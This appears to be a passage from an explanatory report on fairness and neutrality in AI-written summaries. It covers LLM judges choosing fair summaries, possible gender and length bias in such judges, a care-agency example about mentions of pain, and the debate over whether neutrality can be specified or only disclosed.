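Asking a judge about fairness has had mixed results. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, the largest model in each family read its family's summaries and chose the one it judged fairest. The Llama summaries improved on Equal Fairness and stayed about the same on the other measures. The Qwen summaries hardly changed, and the Gemma summaries got worse on every measure except Ratio Fairness.

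The best models of late 2026 may be more reliable than the judges in these studies, which are smaller or older. None of the studies checked whether a judge treats summaries about men and women differently. Fang and colleagues cite work from 2024 that found gender bias in AI judges, so the care agency should test a judge with matched notes before relying on it. An AI judge's bias toward longer text might even favour the agency's summaries that mention pain, since they are a few words longer. That advantage would be accidental and could disappear if someone set a word limit.

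### Whether neutrality can be specified

These standards don't settle whether a summary can be neutral. Some people think neutrality can be defined as a set of requirements and tested. Others think that choosing what to include always means taking a side, and that the honest course is to disclose which one.

Wikipedia's policy illustrates the case for written requirements. People with opposite politics can agree on whether a sentence presents an opinion as a fact, or whether an article mentions the main opposing view. A rule can identify clear failures even if it doesn't settle every hard case. In the tax debate, a summary with both of the left's points and neither of the right's is unfair by both the equal standard and the proportional one. Outsiders can also test and dispute a published rule, which they can't do with an editor's private sense of what matters.

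Many summaries also have a purpose that determines what belongs in them. People use a care summary to decide what help someone needs, so that person's pain is relevant. Nobody has to resolve a political disagreement to see this.

The opposing case starts from the choices someone must make before a rule can operate. A developer who measures political balance has to choose the groups, the labels and the target. Even deciding that a dispute has two sides can favour whoever defined the sides. Critics make this argument about the Habermas Machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the system's goal, training data and voting method all contain a view of what deliberation is for, and Volpe, who objects to making consensus the goal at all.

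Wikipedia's history gives this side some support. Ashkinaze and colleagues quote a researcher who found that Wikipedians understand neutrality more as "a process" than as "an end result". They also cite a study of the article on clean coal technology, in which editors rewrote 39 facts 142 times over three years. The repeated rewriting suggests that the written policy could not settle such questions by itself.

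On this view, a publisher should state who selected the material and by what standard, and preferably offer more than one selection. The summaries that Ri and colleagues studied fit this approach because each openly presents one side's view. A summary labeled left-leaning can still be tested for whether it omits or misstates the left's main argument. Another option is to show the disagreement itself. *Habermolt* (2026) describes Pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's statements and software groups the voters by how they voted, without reducing their views to a single text.

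There is a strong case for disclosing whether a summary of political news uses equal or proportional representation. Both are reasonable but they conflict, and readers who know which one a publisher uses can allow for it. Many readers will see only one summary, though, and a label won't show them what that summary left out.

Disclosure is much less useful when someone has to act on the summary. If the care agency printed a warning that its editors mention pain less often for women than for men, a care manager would still not know which women were in pain.
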